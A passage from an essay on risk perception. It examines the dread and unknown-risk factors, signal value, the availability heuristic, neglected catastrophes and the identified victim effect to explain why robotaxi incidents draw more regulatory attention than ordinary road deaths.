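| Times safer it should be (two groups) | 7.9 and 4.7 | 2.5 and 2.7 | 0.7 and 0.8 |

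The theory predicts the contrast between cars and nuclear power, but nuclear power is the unusual case. Cars were rated close to the average of the 30 hazards, which was 2.84 for dread and 4.32 for control. The ratings are therefore more useful for explaining why nuclear power gets so much attention than why road deaths get so little.

Hazards that scored higher on dread seemed riskier but, puzzlingly, those that scored higher on the unknown factor seemed less risky. When Fox-Glassman and Weber held the other eight traits constant, newness appeared to raise perceived risk. I would not rely on that result, because the traits overlap heavily and their effects are hard to separate with only 30 hazards. In the same analysis, hazards that people could control seemed riskier than those they could not, which is the opposite of what one would expect.

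Nuclear power also became more familiar without becoming acceptable. In 1978, it was an outlier among the hazards on both factors. By 2013, it had fallen to tenth on unknown risk, but its perceived risk was still second only to that of handguns.

### Participants wanted safer roads

The last row of the table suggests that people are not content with road deaths. Participants said motor vehicles would have to be about 5 to 8 times safer to be acceptable, but nuclear power only about 2.5 times safer. The figure for commercial aviation, which ranked second on the dread factor, was below 1, meaning participants would have accepted somewhat more risk than there was.

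Participants were expressing more than a wish for fewer deaths. The instructions told them that if a risk was too high, society should take serious action, such as passing laws to restrict the activity, and reminded them that safety involves trade-offs, such as lower speed limits.

The exact figures are not very reliable. By the same measure, skiing should have been 7 to 12 times safer, while handguns, which had the highest perceived risk, were already about safe enough. Participants also agreed less about this than about how risky the hazards were. However, the general finding that people want more safety than they have predates this sample. In 1978, half of all the judgments were that a hazard should be safer, although by 2013 this had dropped to about a quarter.

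The supposed link between fear and demand for regulation also looks weaker than it once did. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, report that people wanted stricter regulation of hazards that scored higher on the dread factor. In 1978, the risk participants saw in a hazard correlated with how much safer they wanted it to be, at 0.75 and 0.66 in the two groups. Fox-Glassman and Weber found correlations of only 0.19 and 0.25, neither statistically significant.

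One reason may be that the question concerns today's risk, after decades of regulation. People might not ask for safer planes because strict rules have already made planes safe, and dread may have helped bring those rules about. The ratings can't confirm this, but they count against Starr's assumption that people accept the risks they live with. The tolerance of road deaths may reflect what governments and drivers do more than what people want. Some people may want safer roads but dislike speed cameras and lower limits, and others may want those measures but not get them.

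### Small accidents as warnings

Unfamiliarity seems to matter more after something has gone wrong. The 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania killed nobody at the time, and researchers expected few if any later cancer deaths. Yet it led to stricter regulation, higher construction costs and less use of reactors around the world.

Analysts had often modeled the social cost of an accident that kills $N$ people as $N^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ greater than 1 so that one large accident counts for more than many small ones. If $\alpha$ were 1.2, for example, an accident with 100 deaths would count as much as about 250 separate deaths. But an accident with no deaths, such as Three Mile Island, would count as zero for any $\alpha$, so no model of this kind could have predicted the response to it.

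Slovic and colleagues proposed that people also treat an accident as information about future accidents, which they called its signal value. A bus skidding on ice has little signal value because people already know that this happens. A crash caused by badly designed steering in a new car model has a lot, because every car of that model may have the same fault.

In one study, 21 women rated ten imaginary accidents that differed in how many people died and how much the accident revealed about the hazard. The number of deaths predicted how much grief the women thought an accident would cause. How much the accident revealed, rather than the number of deaths, predicted how worried they would be, how widely they thought people should hear about it and how much effort they thought should go into preventing another.

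In a second study, 78 students considered accidents that killed one or two people and rated how strongly each would serve as a warning to society. They did this for 30 hazards whose dread and unknown scores the researchers already had. Signal value had a correlation of 0.58 with dread and 0.71 with unknown risk. The two factors are designed to be uncorrelated with each other, so their contributions add up:

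$$\sqrt{0.58^2 + 0.71^2} \approx 0.92$$

This matches the reported correlation of 0.92 for the two factors combined. Signal value also correlated at 0.94 with how serious the students thought the accident was, even though the number of deaths stayed the same.

These studies were small, and they asked students, not regulators, about imaginary accidents. But their findings fit the Waymo freeway order better than a general fear of machines does. The cars that entered the construction zone hurt nobody, but the whole fleet shared their software, much like the cars with bad steering. When a human driver makes the same mistake, we learn almost nothing about other drivers. Whether this response is rational depends on how much an accident actually reveals.

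### Driving instead of flying

Questionnaires don't show whether dread changes what people do when their own lives are at stake. The best-known evidence on this comes from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), which studied American road deaths after the 2001 terrorist attacks. Gigerenzer reasoned that if people drove instead of flying, more of them would die, since driving is more dangerous per mile.

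Gigerenzer compared road deaths in October to December 2001 with the average for the same months of 1996 to 2000. According to Science News' *9/11's Fatal Road Toll*, there were 353 more deaths than average, while 266 people died on the four hijacked planes. He later extended the analysis to a full year and estimated that about 1,500 people had died because they avoided flying.

The three-month excess is only about 3 percent of the deaths in a normal quarter then. Changes in the weather, the economy or drinking could produce part of a difference that small, and a five-year average does not correct for them. A recession and new airport security lines would also have reduced flying even if no one had dreaded it.

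A critical reply, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?*, raises another problem, the ecological fallacy, which means drawing conclusions about individuals from population figures. National statistics can show that Americans flew less and that more of them died on the roads, but not that the people who died would otherwise have flown. They could have been people who never flew, or who drove badly because they were upset.

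*9/11, Act II* (Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer, 2012) found that the increase in traffic deaths after the attacks varied widely by region, and that differences in how much driving increased best explained this variation. This makes it less likely that the national increase in deaths was a coincidence, though it does not identify who switched from planes to cars. Being close to New York had some effect on how much driving increased, but having plenty of highways and cars nearby had more.

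*Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* reports that Spaniards avoided trains for a time after the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, but without extra deaths on the roads. So dread can probably make people give up a safer way of traveling, but whether more of them die depends on what they do instead. Both cases involve deliberate attacks, and people who feared another attack in late 2001 had no way of knowing that none would come. An ordinary accident might have a weaker effect.

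### Averages and individuals

Around 2000, the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected that the approach looks stronger than it is because it relies on averages. Dread and the other traits can explain most of the differences between hazards' average ratings, but by his account they explain only about a fifth of the variation in individuals' ratings.

Both figures can be true at once. Suppose that a hazard's traits explain 20 percent of the variation in individual ratings and that the other 80 percent consists of personal differences unrelated from one person to the next. Averaging over 75 people divides the personal part by 75 but leaves the shared part alone. The traits then explain

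$$\frac{20}{20 + 80/75} \approx 95 \text{ percent}$$

of the variation in the averages. A researcher who saw only the averages could easily think that dread accounts for nearly everything.

Well before Sjöberg wrote, Slovic and colleagues had reexamined the ratings of 95 laypeople to see, one hazard at a time, whether those who dreaded a hazard more also thought it riskier. The correlation reached 0.20 for only 13 of the 30 hazards, and a correlation of 0.20 explains just 4 percent of the variation. The perceived chance that a mishap would be fatal correlated with perceived risk at that level for 22 hazards. Slovic and colleagues called this modest support for their theory.

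They also had reasons to expect low correlations. Individual ratings contain careless mistakes, which averaging removes. People also differ in how freely they use the ends of a scale. If everyone dreads nuclear power about equally, dread can't explain why some people think it riskier than others do, even if dread is the reason they all think it risky. An earlier study of nuclear power by Gardner and colleagues avoided this last problem by recruiting people likely to disagree, including Sierra Club members, carwash attendants and nuclear engineers. Many of the usual relationships appeared across its 367 respondents.

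I think the reply is about half successful. The asymmetry is a difference between hazards, so a theory of average ratings may be the right kind to explain it. But Sjöberg's point still limits what dread can explain, because we can't assume that the people who complain to a regulator about robotaxis, or the officials who read the complaints, feel the most dread.

### Driverless cars and other AI on the two dimensions

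*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) describes AI as a typical case of a risk that is very new and that people feel they have little control over.

 

That placement comes from theory, not from ratings like those of 1978, and driverless cars only partly fit it. Their crashes are much like those of other cars. Passengers have no control over the car, but pedestrians don't control human-driven cars either. Driverless cars therefore probably rank above ordinary cars on dread but well below nuclear power.

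Harms from self-driving cars partly fit the unknown dimension, because their source is new and outsiders can't easily tell why the software did what it did. But they are immediate and visible, unlike the harms from radiation or pesticides. If the pattern in the signal studies holds, small incidents should draw a strong response for now and a weaker one as the cars become routine.

Other uses of AI combine dread and unknown risk differently. When a chatbot gives bad medical advice, the harm may come later, fall on one person at a time and never be traced to its cause. Such a harm is high on unknown risk but low on dread, and Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants tended to rate hazards with that combination as less risky. An AI system that helped someone make a pathogen, or that its developers could no longer control, would be new, poorly understood and potentially catastrophic, much as nuclear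 power seemed in 1978.

Rafe and colleagues also analyzed a Pew Research Center survey of 5,255 American adults, sorting them into four groups by their views of AI. The groups that worried more about AI also saw speeding, drunk driving and other ordinary road hazards as more serious problems. This is some evidence against the idea that people fear machines because they are complacent about human drivers. How people compared AI with human driving depended on trust, not on how worried they were about AI in general.

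## Availability, news coverage and neglected catastrophes

People may also react more strongly to a stalled robotaxi than to a road death because the robotaxi is easier to remember. This explanation, called availability, differs from dread, which is about how a hazard feels. Availability helps to explain which harms get attention, but it is less useful for explaining why some of them lead to rules. It also does not explain why road deaths get so little response, because people already know they are common.

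### Judging by what comes to mind

Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed in *Availability* that people often estimate how common something is by how easily they can think of instances. This usually works, since common things tend to be easier to recall, but it fails when something other than frequency makes the instances memorable.

In one experiment, people listened to a recording of 39 names. Some heard 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and others heard 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. When asked whether the list had more men or more women, 80 of 99 listeners wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Other listeners tried to write down the names and remembered, on average, about 12 of the 19 famous ones but only 8 of the 20 others.

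Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, looked for the same kind of error in beliefs about death. They gave 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters 106 pairs of causes of death and asked which cause in each pair killed more Americans. Stroke killed 85 percent more people than all accidents combined, but only 20 percent of the students and 23 percent of the League members chose stroke. Most of the students also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, though asthma killed about 20 times as many. Warning a later group of students about the bias did not improve their answers.

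The researchers suspected that news coverage played a part, so they examined 184 days of the local newspaper in Eugene, Oregon. It had reported almost ten times as many homicides as suicides, although suicide was the more common cause of death.

### Road deaths did not seem rare

People did not badly underestimate road deaths in the 1978 data, although they should have if availability explained the tolerance of those deaths. In another experiment, 31 students estimated the yearly deaths from each cause, knowing only that electrocution killed about 1,000 Americans a year.

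| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Students' average estimate | Estimate as share of actual | Deaths in the newspaper, 184 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle accidents | 55,350 | 33,884 | 61% | 298 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 1,019 | 3% | 0 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 4,737 | 2% | 12 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 21,503 | 3% | 49 |

The students underestimated road deaths, but their estimate was far more accurate than those for the major diseases. The newspaper also reported slightly more road deaths than homicides, although it gave homicides three and a half times as much space.

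Coverage today looks similar. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared how often 15 causes of death killed people in the United States in 2023 with how often news articles mentioned them. Heart disease and cancer caused 56 percent of these deaths but got 7 percent of the coverage, while homicide's share of coverage in the *New York Times* was 43 times its share of deaths. Accidents caused 7.8 percent of the deaths and got 9.7 percent of that newspaper's coverage. The category combines crashes with falls and other accidents, but these figures don't suggest that the press ignores accidental death.

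A weaker version of the explanation may still be right. People may know the total but be unable to picture any particular crash, because the short reports are so similar. Availability would then explain what holds people's attention rather than how often they think harms occur.

### Newspapers or acquaintances

In their 1978 study, Lichtenstein and colleagues did not formally test whether people overestimated dramatic causes of death more than undramatic ones, though researchers have long cited the study as proof that the news distorts people's sense of risk.

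Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, ran that test on the original American data and on two later studies, one German and one Swiss, that had measured both news coverage and people's estimates. In all three countries, the media gave dramatic causes more than their share of attention, but people overestimated those causes only in the American data. In the three studies combined, the evidence favored no difference between dramatic and undramatic causes by about seven to one.

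People's estimates followed the number of deaths they could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances. Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, had already found that this kind of recall predicted judgments well. On another simple account, which did equally well, people keep a roughly accurate count of deaths, but errors pull their guesses toward the average. They would therefore overestimate deaths from rare causes and underestimate deaths from common ones, however vivid the causes are.

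These results are compatible with availability, since recalling deaths among acquaintances is also judging by what comes to mind, but they weaken the claim that news coverage controls what people believe. The evidence is limited because the two later studies had only 45 and 85 participants, and Pachur was an author of both. When Pachur added eight more sets of estimates, for which nobody had measured news coverage, the overall result became inconclusive. He also notes that the news may affect how much people worry about a hazard even if it doesn't affect how common they think it is.

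Most people know somebody who has been hurt in an ordinary car crash and nobody who has been hurt by a robotaxi. If they judge how common injuries are by the people they know, they should correctly conclude that robotaxi injuries are rare. A mistaken belief about frequency would then not explain a strong reaction to a robotaxi story.

### From an event to a regulation

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain how a memorable event could lead to a regulation without most people ever looking at the evidence. They call the process an availability cascade, and it works roughly as follows:

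1. Something happens that makes a good example of a danger.
2. Journalists report it repeatedly, often with encouragement from activists, whom the authors call availability entrepreneurs.
3. People who know little about the danger see that others are worried and conclude that there must be a reason.
4. Some of those who doubt the danger keep quiet, because they don't want to seem callous or ignorant. The worry then looks more unanimous than it is, which persuades more people.
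5. Legislators, agencies and courts respond, and their response makes more news.

Kuran and Sunstein accept that such campaigns sometimes do good. A cascade can develop whether or not the danger that started it is real and serious.

One case is Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples to keep the fruit on the tree until it ripened. In February 1989, the CBS program *60 Minutes* reported that Alar could give children cancer, relying on a study by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. Parents threw apples away, several large school districts stopped serving them, and sales fell sharply. By June, the manufacturer had stopped selling Alar for use on food in the United States.

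The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had estimated that a lifetime of eating treated food would cause about 45 cancers per million people. If all 250 million Americans had faced that risk over 70-year lives, it would have caused about 160 cancers a year. About 45,000 people a year were dying on the roads at the time. Kuran and Sunstein see the episode as an overreaction to a small risk.

Defenders of the campaign point out that the EPA decided to seek a ban more than three weeks before the broadcast. The agency had proposed a ban in 1985 but held off because its scientific advisers found the animal studies too weak. On February 1, 1989, it announced that it would seek a ban after all because of new tests. Apple growers later sued CBS and lost because they could not show that its report was false.

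The broadcast explains the panic over apples, and probably why Alar disappeared within four months rather than after a long legal process. But the defenders are right that it can't explain why the EPA wanted a ban. So the cascade here affected the timing of the outcome more than the outcome itself.

In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) criticize Sunstein's work on risk more broadly. They argue that people's views about risks express their cultural values and are not simply mistakes about probability. A parent angry about Alar may have thought that companies had no right to put an unnecessary chemical on children's food. A low estimate of cancer cases would not have answered that objection.

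The theory also has a selection problem. Many memorable events lead to no regulation, and researchers miss them if they look for cascades by starting with regulations and working backwards. The first four steps of a cascade can all take place without the fifth. In December 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Few events have had more coverage or more determined campaigners, yet four months later the US Senate rejected a bill to expand background checks on gun buyers.

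### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Fortune (2025) reports that Waymo's driverless cars stalled, some in the middle of intersections, where drivers had to swerve around them. People posted videos of the stranded cars, and Waymo paused its service that day.

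Nobody was hurt, whereas about 100 people die on American roads on an average day.

Availability explains the difference in attention well. The Waymos all stopped in one city on one evening, and they looked strange. The day's fatal crashes would have been scattered around the country, and few would have made more than local news. Successes get even less attention than ordinary crashes. Waymo says its cars handled 7,000 dark traffic signals successfully, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), but people rarely share videos of cars crossing intersections normally.

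However, the power cut also gave people a reason, unrelated to memory, to worry about a larger emergency. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Newsday that the overload of Waymo's remote staff looked like an "operational management failure" and that the company should have suspended service sooner. In California Insider's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage*, he asks what would happen in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads. An emergency like that could kill people who were nowhere near a robotaxi. The stalled cars therefore had high signal value, unlike the day's road deaths.

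Attention did not quickly lead to a rule. Waymo promised a software update within days. After Waymos added to traffic jams on July 4, 2026, Mayor Daniel Lurie asked California's transportation secretary for statewide standards for robotaxis during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). Later that month, Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026) described proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders. In November, Waymo agreed to pause its San Francisco service ahead of a storm (St. Clair, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*, 2026).

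The known responses over those 11 months were therefore mostly requests, proposals and voluntary steps. The November freeway order was different because the DMV already had the power to restrict Waymo's permit. Availability draws attention to a harm, but it doesn't provide the authority to act, a party to act against or a remedy to demand, and making a rule requires all three.

How easily a danger comes to mind may influence whether officials try to guard against it. Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What?*, points out that nobody can be cautious about everything, because each precaution creates risks of its own. Keeping robotaxis off the road, for example, leaves more driving to people. He argues that when caution seems to favor one option, it is often because the risks of the other are easier to call to mind.

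### Catastrophes with no examples

Wiener (2016) argues in *The tragedy of the uncommons* that people neglect disasters that have never happened, as we would expect if they neglect what they can't easily picture. The title refers to the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource, such as a fishery, because each gains by taking more. Societies can learn to solve that problem because they watch the fish disappear and try again elsewhere. They can't learn this way from a catastrophe that happens only once or leaves nobody to learn from it.

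Wiener gives three reasons for the neglect. One is low availability, since people have no past case to remember. This is true whether they rely on the news or on acquaintances, because neither can supply an example of human extinction.

Another reason is mass numbing, which means that concern fails to grow in proportion to the number of victims. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses the same pattern as scope neglect in *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008). In one experiment he describes, three groups said how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. In another, researchers described a risk of death from drinking water and asked people what they would pay to remove it. Making the risk 600 times larger only quadrupled the amount, from $3.78 to $15.23. If concern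 grows as a power $\beta$ of the number of deaths, that result implies

$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln 600} \approx 0.22$$

At that rate, a disaster that killed a billion people would cause only about 4.5 times as much concern as one that killed a million.

This seems to contradict older models of accidents, in which an event's harm to society grows faster than the number of deaths. Both can be true for different ranges of death tolls. A crash that kills 200 people may well trouble us more than 200 crashes that kill one person each, while few of us can feel any difference between 100 million deaths and a billion.

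The payment surveys probably exaggerate people's insensitivity to scale. Each group asked about birds saw only one number, so nobody could compare, and people can't offer 600 times as much money when the smaller amount is already noticeable to them. In many other surveys, people offer more for larger benefits, though rarely in proportion. Even a much weaker insensitivity would matter when the possible tolls differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

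Wiener's remaining reason is about incentives rather than psychology. The threat of a lawsuit or a fine deters a company only up to the value of what it owns. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $10 million. It has no financial reason to spend $50 million to remove the risk, although society would gain 20 times that amount. If the accident would kill everyone, there would be no courts left to penalize the company and no voters left to punish the officials who allowed it.

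### Unprecedented dangers that got attention

People have sometimes taken precautions against a danger before it hurt anyone. In 1974, with no accident to prompt them, a group of prominent biologists called for a pause in certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating a dangerous microbe. They and their colleagues agreed on precautions at a conference in Asilomar, California, in 1975, and the National Institutes of Health issued guidelines the next year for the research it funded.

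Asteroids are another example. No large impact has happened in recorded history, but in 1998 NASA set out to find 90 percent of the nearby asteroids more than a kilometer wide, and it largely succeeded. In 1994, the astronomers Clark Chapman and David Morrison had estimated that an impact big enough to kill about 1.5 billion people happens roughly once in 500,000 years, which works out to 3,000 expected deaths a year.

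A defender of the availability explanation could say that people had indirect examples. Astronomers watched a comet hit Jupiter in 1994, and two films about impacts came out in 1998. Tversky and Kahneman thought that an easily imagined scenario could have the same effect as a memory. But if films and scenarios count, almost any danger that gets attention will count as available, and the theory becomes hard to test.

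In both cases, a small group of experts also understood the danger, wanted a specific and fairly inexpensive remedy, and faced little organized opposition. This fits another of Wiener's observations, that experts worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, while the public often worries more about memorable dangers that have already occurred. Catastrophes can be neglected even when they have a precedent. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people, yet most countries were still badly prepared for COVID-19.

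The asteroid figures also show how hard it is to tell whether people are neglecting a catastrophe. NASA spent only about $4 million a year on the search in its early years, but that may have been reasonable, since road crashes kill more than a million people a year worldwide, hundreds of times the expected deaths from asteroids. A danger may get little attention because it is unlikely, not because people can't picture it. Astronomers can estimate the odds of an impact from craters and telescope surveys, but nobody has a similar record for a new technology. Wiener himself warns that poorly chosen precautions against one catastrophe could make another more likely.

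### Three classes of harm

The asymmetry defined so far is between routine harms, which society neglects, and novel, memorable harms, which it treats strictly. Wiener's argument adds a third class, unprecedented catastrophes, which society also neglects.

Infectious disease includes familiar, conspicuous and neglected threats. Seasonal flu kills tens of thousands of Americans in a bad winter without much public alarm. In 2014, Ebola killed two people in the United States, and the governors of New York and New Jersey ordered quarantines for health workers returning from West Africa, even those without symptoms. At the time, the treaty banning biological weapons had a permanent support staff of three or four people, although an engineered pathogen might kill more people than either disease.

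Flu and the risk of an engineered pandemic both get less attention than Ebola did. Flu deaths are too familiar to be news, and an engineered pandemic has not happened, so there are no deaths to report. Better death statistics could help with flu but would do little for engineered pandemics, where the case for acting has to rest on expert judgment.

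## Identified and statistical victims

Another possible cause of the asymmetry is the identified victim effect, the tendency to do more for a particular known person than for an unknown one at equal risk. Small experiments in the early 2000s seemed to establish this effect, but larger ones have mostly failed to find it. Even if it is real, it doesn't apply to a catastrophe that has never happened, which has no victims to identify. It also can't explain why people treat deaths caused by driverless cars differently from other road deaths, because the victims of human drivers are identifiable too.

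### What makes a victim identified

The economist Thomas Schelling described the contrast in a 1968 essay, *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*. If a six-year-old girl needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas, he wrote, many strangers will mail in small donations. But if hospitals will get slightly worse without a new sales tax and a few more patients will die, hardly anyone will cry or write a check. Schelling called the girl's life an individual life and the patients' lives statistical lives. His essay helped start the work that led to the monetary value agencies now put on a statistical life.

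The usual real example is Jessica McClure, or "Baby Jessica," a toddler who fell down a well in Texas in 1987. The public sent her family more than $700,000. She differed from a statistical victim in four ways:

- It was already settled who the victim was. People can know that much without knowing anything else about the person.
- The public knew her name and had seen her picture.
- She was one person, not a group.
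- She was the only person at risk, so saving her meant saving everyone in the well. A highway barrier that saves one driver saves a tiny share of the people who use the road.

Researchers often fail to separate the possible causes of the identifiable victim effect. In *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) made an early attempt to test four of them separately: how vivid the victim is, whether the death is certain or only probable, whether people judge before or after the event, and what share of those at risk would die. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, report that only the last had strong support. For example, ten deaths in a village of 200 trouble people more than ten deaths in a country of millions. If this share explains the effect, victims' names and faces might matter very little.

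### Experiments that found an effect

Names and pictures also tell people something about a victim, such as her age, and people may respond to that information rather than to the fact that she has been identified. Small and Loewenstein avoided this problem by varying only whether the victim had already been determined. In an experiment with 76 students, everyone received tokens worth $10, and then half lost theirs in a draw. Each student who still had tokens could give some to one of the losers. Some drew the loser's number just before deciding how much to give, and others drew it just afterward. Nobody learned whose number it was. Students who had already drawn a number gave $3.42 on average, and the others gave $2.12.

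The researchers then tested the same idea with a real charity. They paid 234 people in Pittsburgh $5 each to fill out a survey and gave them a letter from Habitat for Humanity, which builds homes for families in need. The letter described four families. In one version, the charity had already chosen which of them would get the next house, but the letter did not identify the chosen family. In the other, the charity had not yet chosen. People gave an average of $2.93 when the family had been chosen and $2.33 when it had not.

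Both results are fairly weak. The difference in the field experiment only just reached statistical significance. In the laboratory experiment, the researchers assigned whole groups of about ten students to a single condition, so the sample was effectively about eight groups, but they analysed each student as a separate observation.

In *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, Kogut and Ritov (2005) tested how names, pictures and the number of victims affect giving. They asked 247 Israeli students how much they would give toward a drug for one sick child or for eight, with the same total cost either way. For one child, the average offer was 47 shekels with no details and 84 with an age, name and picture. For eight children, it was about 44 shekels with or without those details. A second study, with 112 students, also found that details raised offers only for a single child. In a third, 78 students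 could give real money, and those who saw one child gave about twice as much as those who saw eight.

The best-known experiments are in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006). The researchers paid 121 people on a campus $5 each and then showed them a donation request from Save the Children. Some saw a photograph and short description of a hungry girl, and others read statistics about hunger in several African countries. The first group donated an average of $2.83 and the second $1.17.

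Half of the participants had first read a short lesson about the effect, which contrasted Baby Jessica with the thousands of children who would die in car accidents that year. The lesson cut the average gift to the girl to $1.36 but left gifts in response to the statistics almost unchanged, at $1.26, so it apparently made people more consistent but less generous overall. In a later study, printing the statistics next to the girl's story reduced gifts from $2.38 to $1.43.

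| Experiment with real money | What differed | Participants in the whole experiment | Average gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and Loewenstein, laboratory | Loser's number not yet drawn, or already drawn | 76 | $2.12 and $3.42 |
| Small and Loewenstein, field | Family not yet chosen, or already chosen | 234 | $2.33 and $2.93 |
| Kogut and Ritov, third study | Eight pictured children, or one | 78 | 3.22 and 6.37 shekels |
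| Small and colleagues, first study, no lesson | Statistics, or one pictured girl | 121 | $1.17 and $2.83 |

The largest difference in the table comes from comparing the two Save the Children requests, which is also the least controlled comparison. The requests differed in all four of the ways that Baby Jessica differs from a statistical victim, so nobody can tell which of them mattered.

### Larger studies that found none

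In 2023, Maier, Wong and Feldman published an attempt to replicate the Save the Children experiments. FORRT's database of replications lists the attempt as failed in its entry for the original paper, *Sympathy and callousness*. Whether people saw an identified victim explained essentially none of the variation in how much they offered (the data were compatible with at most 0.3 percent), compared with about 6 percent in the first of the original studies.

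The same three researchers reanalyzed a 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley, which had combined 41 results from 22 experiments. Lee and Feeley had found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, which explains only a quarter of one percent of the variation. Feldman adds, in a signed review of another team's research plan, that the three studies with the most statistical power had found almost no effect. One of them had 12,802 participants and a correlation of 0.004.

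Small studies can exaggerate an average like this because researchers and journals are more likely to publish positive results than null ones. When Maier and colleagues corrected for this publication bias, the average correlation fell to 0.002. The evidence was about 15 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

Identifying a victim could help some appeals and hurt others, even if the average effect is near zero. Lee and Feeley found the effect mainly for a single victim, and for appeals with features such as a photograph of a poor child who was not to blame. *Heterogeneity in charitable giving preferences from over 2 million decisions worldwide*, a preprint based on an online game with 257,000 players, reports that the effect varied greatly with the material and often reversed. If nobody can predict its direction, the effect does little to explain why regulators treat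 one hazard more strictly than another.

The second study by Kogut and Ritov has also failed to replicate. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, recruited 2,003 Americans online and kept 1,835 after exclusions. About half of them, roughly eight times the original sample, were in groups that matched the original design. Neither a picture nor the number of children affected how much these people offered or how distressed they felt. The other participants were told the children's nationality, and they offered somewhat less for named and pictured Russian children than for American ones, so a name and a face can apparently reduce help if they mark the victim as an outsider.

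### Hypothetical donations

Supporters of the effect can object that people in both replications only imagined giving money, whereas Small and colleagues collected actual dollar bills. People with no money at stake may claim to be equally generous to everyone. Maier and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and called for new tests with real donations. Small still presented the effect as real in a November 2023 interview with the podcast Social Science Bites.

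The objection is weaker against the replication by Majumder and colleagues, because Kogut and Ritov found their effect with hypothetical money in two of their three studies, including the one that was repeated. A better objection to this replication is that it limited offers to $5, while the Israeli students in the original study could name any amount. The average offer was about $3, and many people offered the maximum, so the limit could have hidden a difference.

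Studies outside the laboratory provide little evidence that people give more to identified victims than to statistical ones. In an experiment reported by Lesner and Rasmussen (2014), a charity mailed appeals to more than 25,000 past donors. A letter about one identified victim did not raise significantly more money than a letter about statistical victims. Meier (2023), in *Compassion for all*, studied more than 60,000 GoFundMe campaigns and found that those picturing more people raised at least as much as those picturing fewer. However, Meier studied the number of victims, not whether donors could identify them, and GoFundMe visitors see many campaigns side by side, which may make them pay more attention to numbers.

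In some experiments, identifying victims failed to increase giving or reduced it. *Victim's identification and social categorization* (Regasa, Galmarini and Porro, 2024) found that donors gave more on average to unidentified recipients. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) reports five studies with 7,996 people, four of which tested identification. Identifying a child generally made people feel more, but it never made them offer more money. In an appeal about childhood cancer, people offered less after reading a letter from a dead child's parents than after reading about the hospital's work. The offers were hypothetical. Västfjäll had earlier published evidence with Slovic that people care most about a single child, so the team was not made up of skeptics of the effect.

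The online game provides less evidence than its size suggests. Bekkers (2026) notes in *PREreview of Heterogeneity in charitable giving preferences from over 2 million decisions* that the players chose to take part and that only 18,820 of their decisions, less than 1 percent of the total, could have had real consequences.

Seeing a victim's name and picture probably doesn't make people noticeably more generous in general. Small and Loewenstein's narrower finding, that people give more when the victim has already been chosen, is uncertain rather than refuted, because neither failed replication tested it separately. Cases such as Baby Jessica's are poor evidence because they are famous for having attracted so much money. Most GoFundMe campaigns are for people whose names and photographs are shown, and Meier notes that most campaigns fall short of their targets.

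### Named victims on the road

Elaine Herzberg became known around the world after Uber's test car killed her in Tempe in 2018. The pedestrians human drivers killed that year also had names and families, but fewer strangers learned who they were. This difference reflects news coverage more than whether a victim was identified.

Deaths caused by human drivers can also lead to changes in the law. In 1980, a drunk driver in California killed a 13-year-old girl, Cari Lightner, and her mother founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving. Four years later, Congress pushed the states to raise the drinking age to 21. The parents of young people whose deaths were linked to chatbots have campaigned in a similar way. These campaigns had identified victims, but they also had organizers, someone to blame and a remedy to demand, so they do not show how much effect an identified victim has alone.

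Identification could still matter in another way, because the people a driverless car saves never learn that it saved them. Someone hurt in a Waymo crash can sue the company or speak at a hearing. If Waymo's comparison with human drivers is right, its cars have also prevented about 840 injury crashes, but nobody can identify the people who would have been hurt. A regulator who banned the cars would not face families who could trace a death to the ban.

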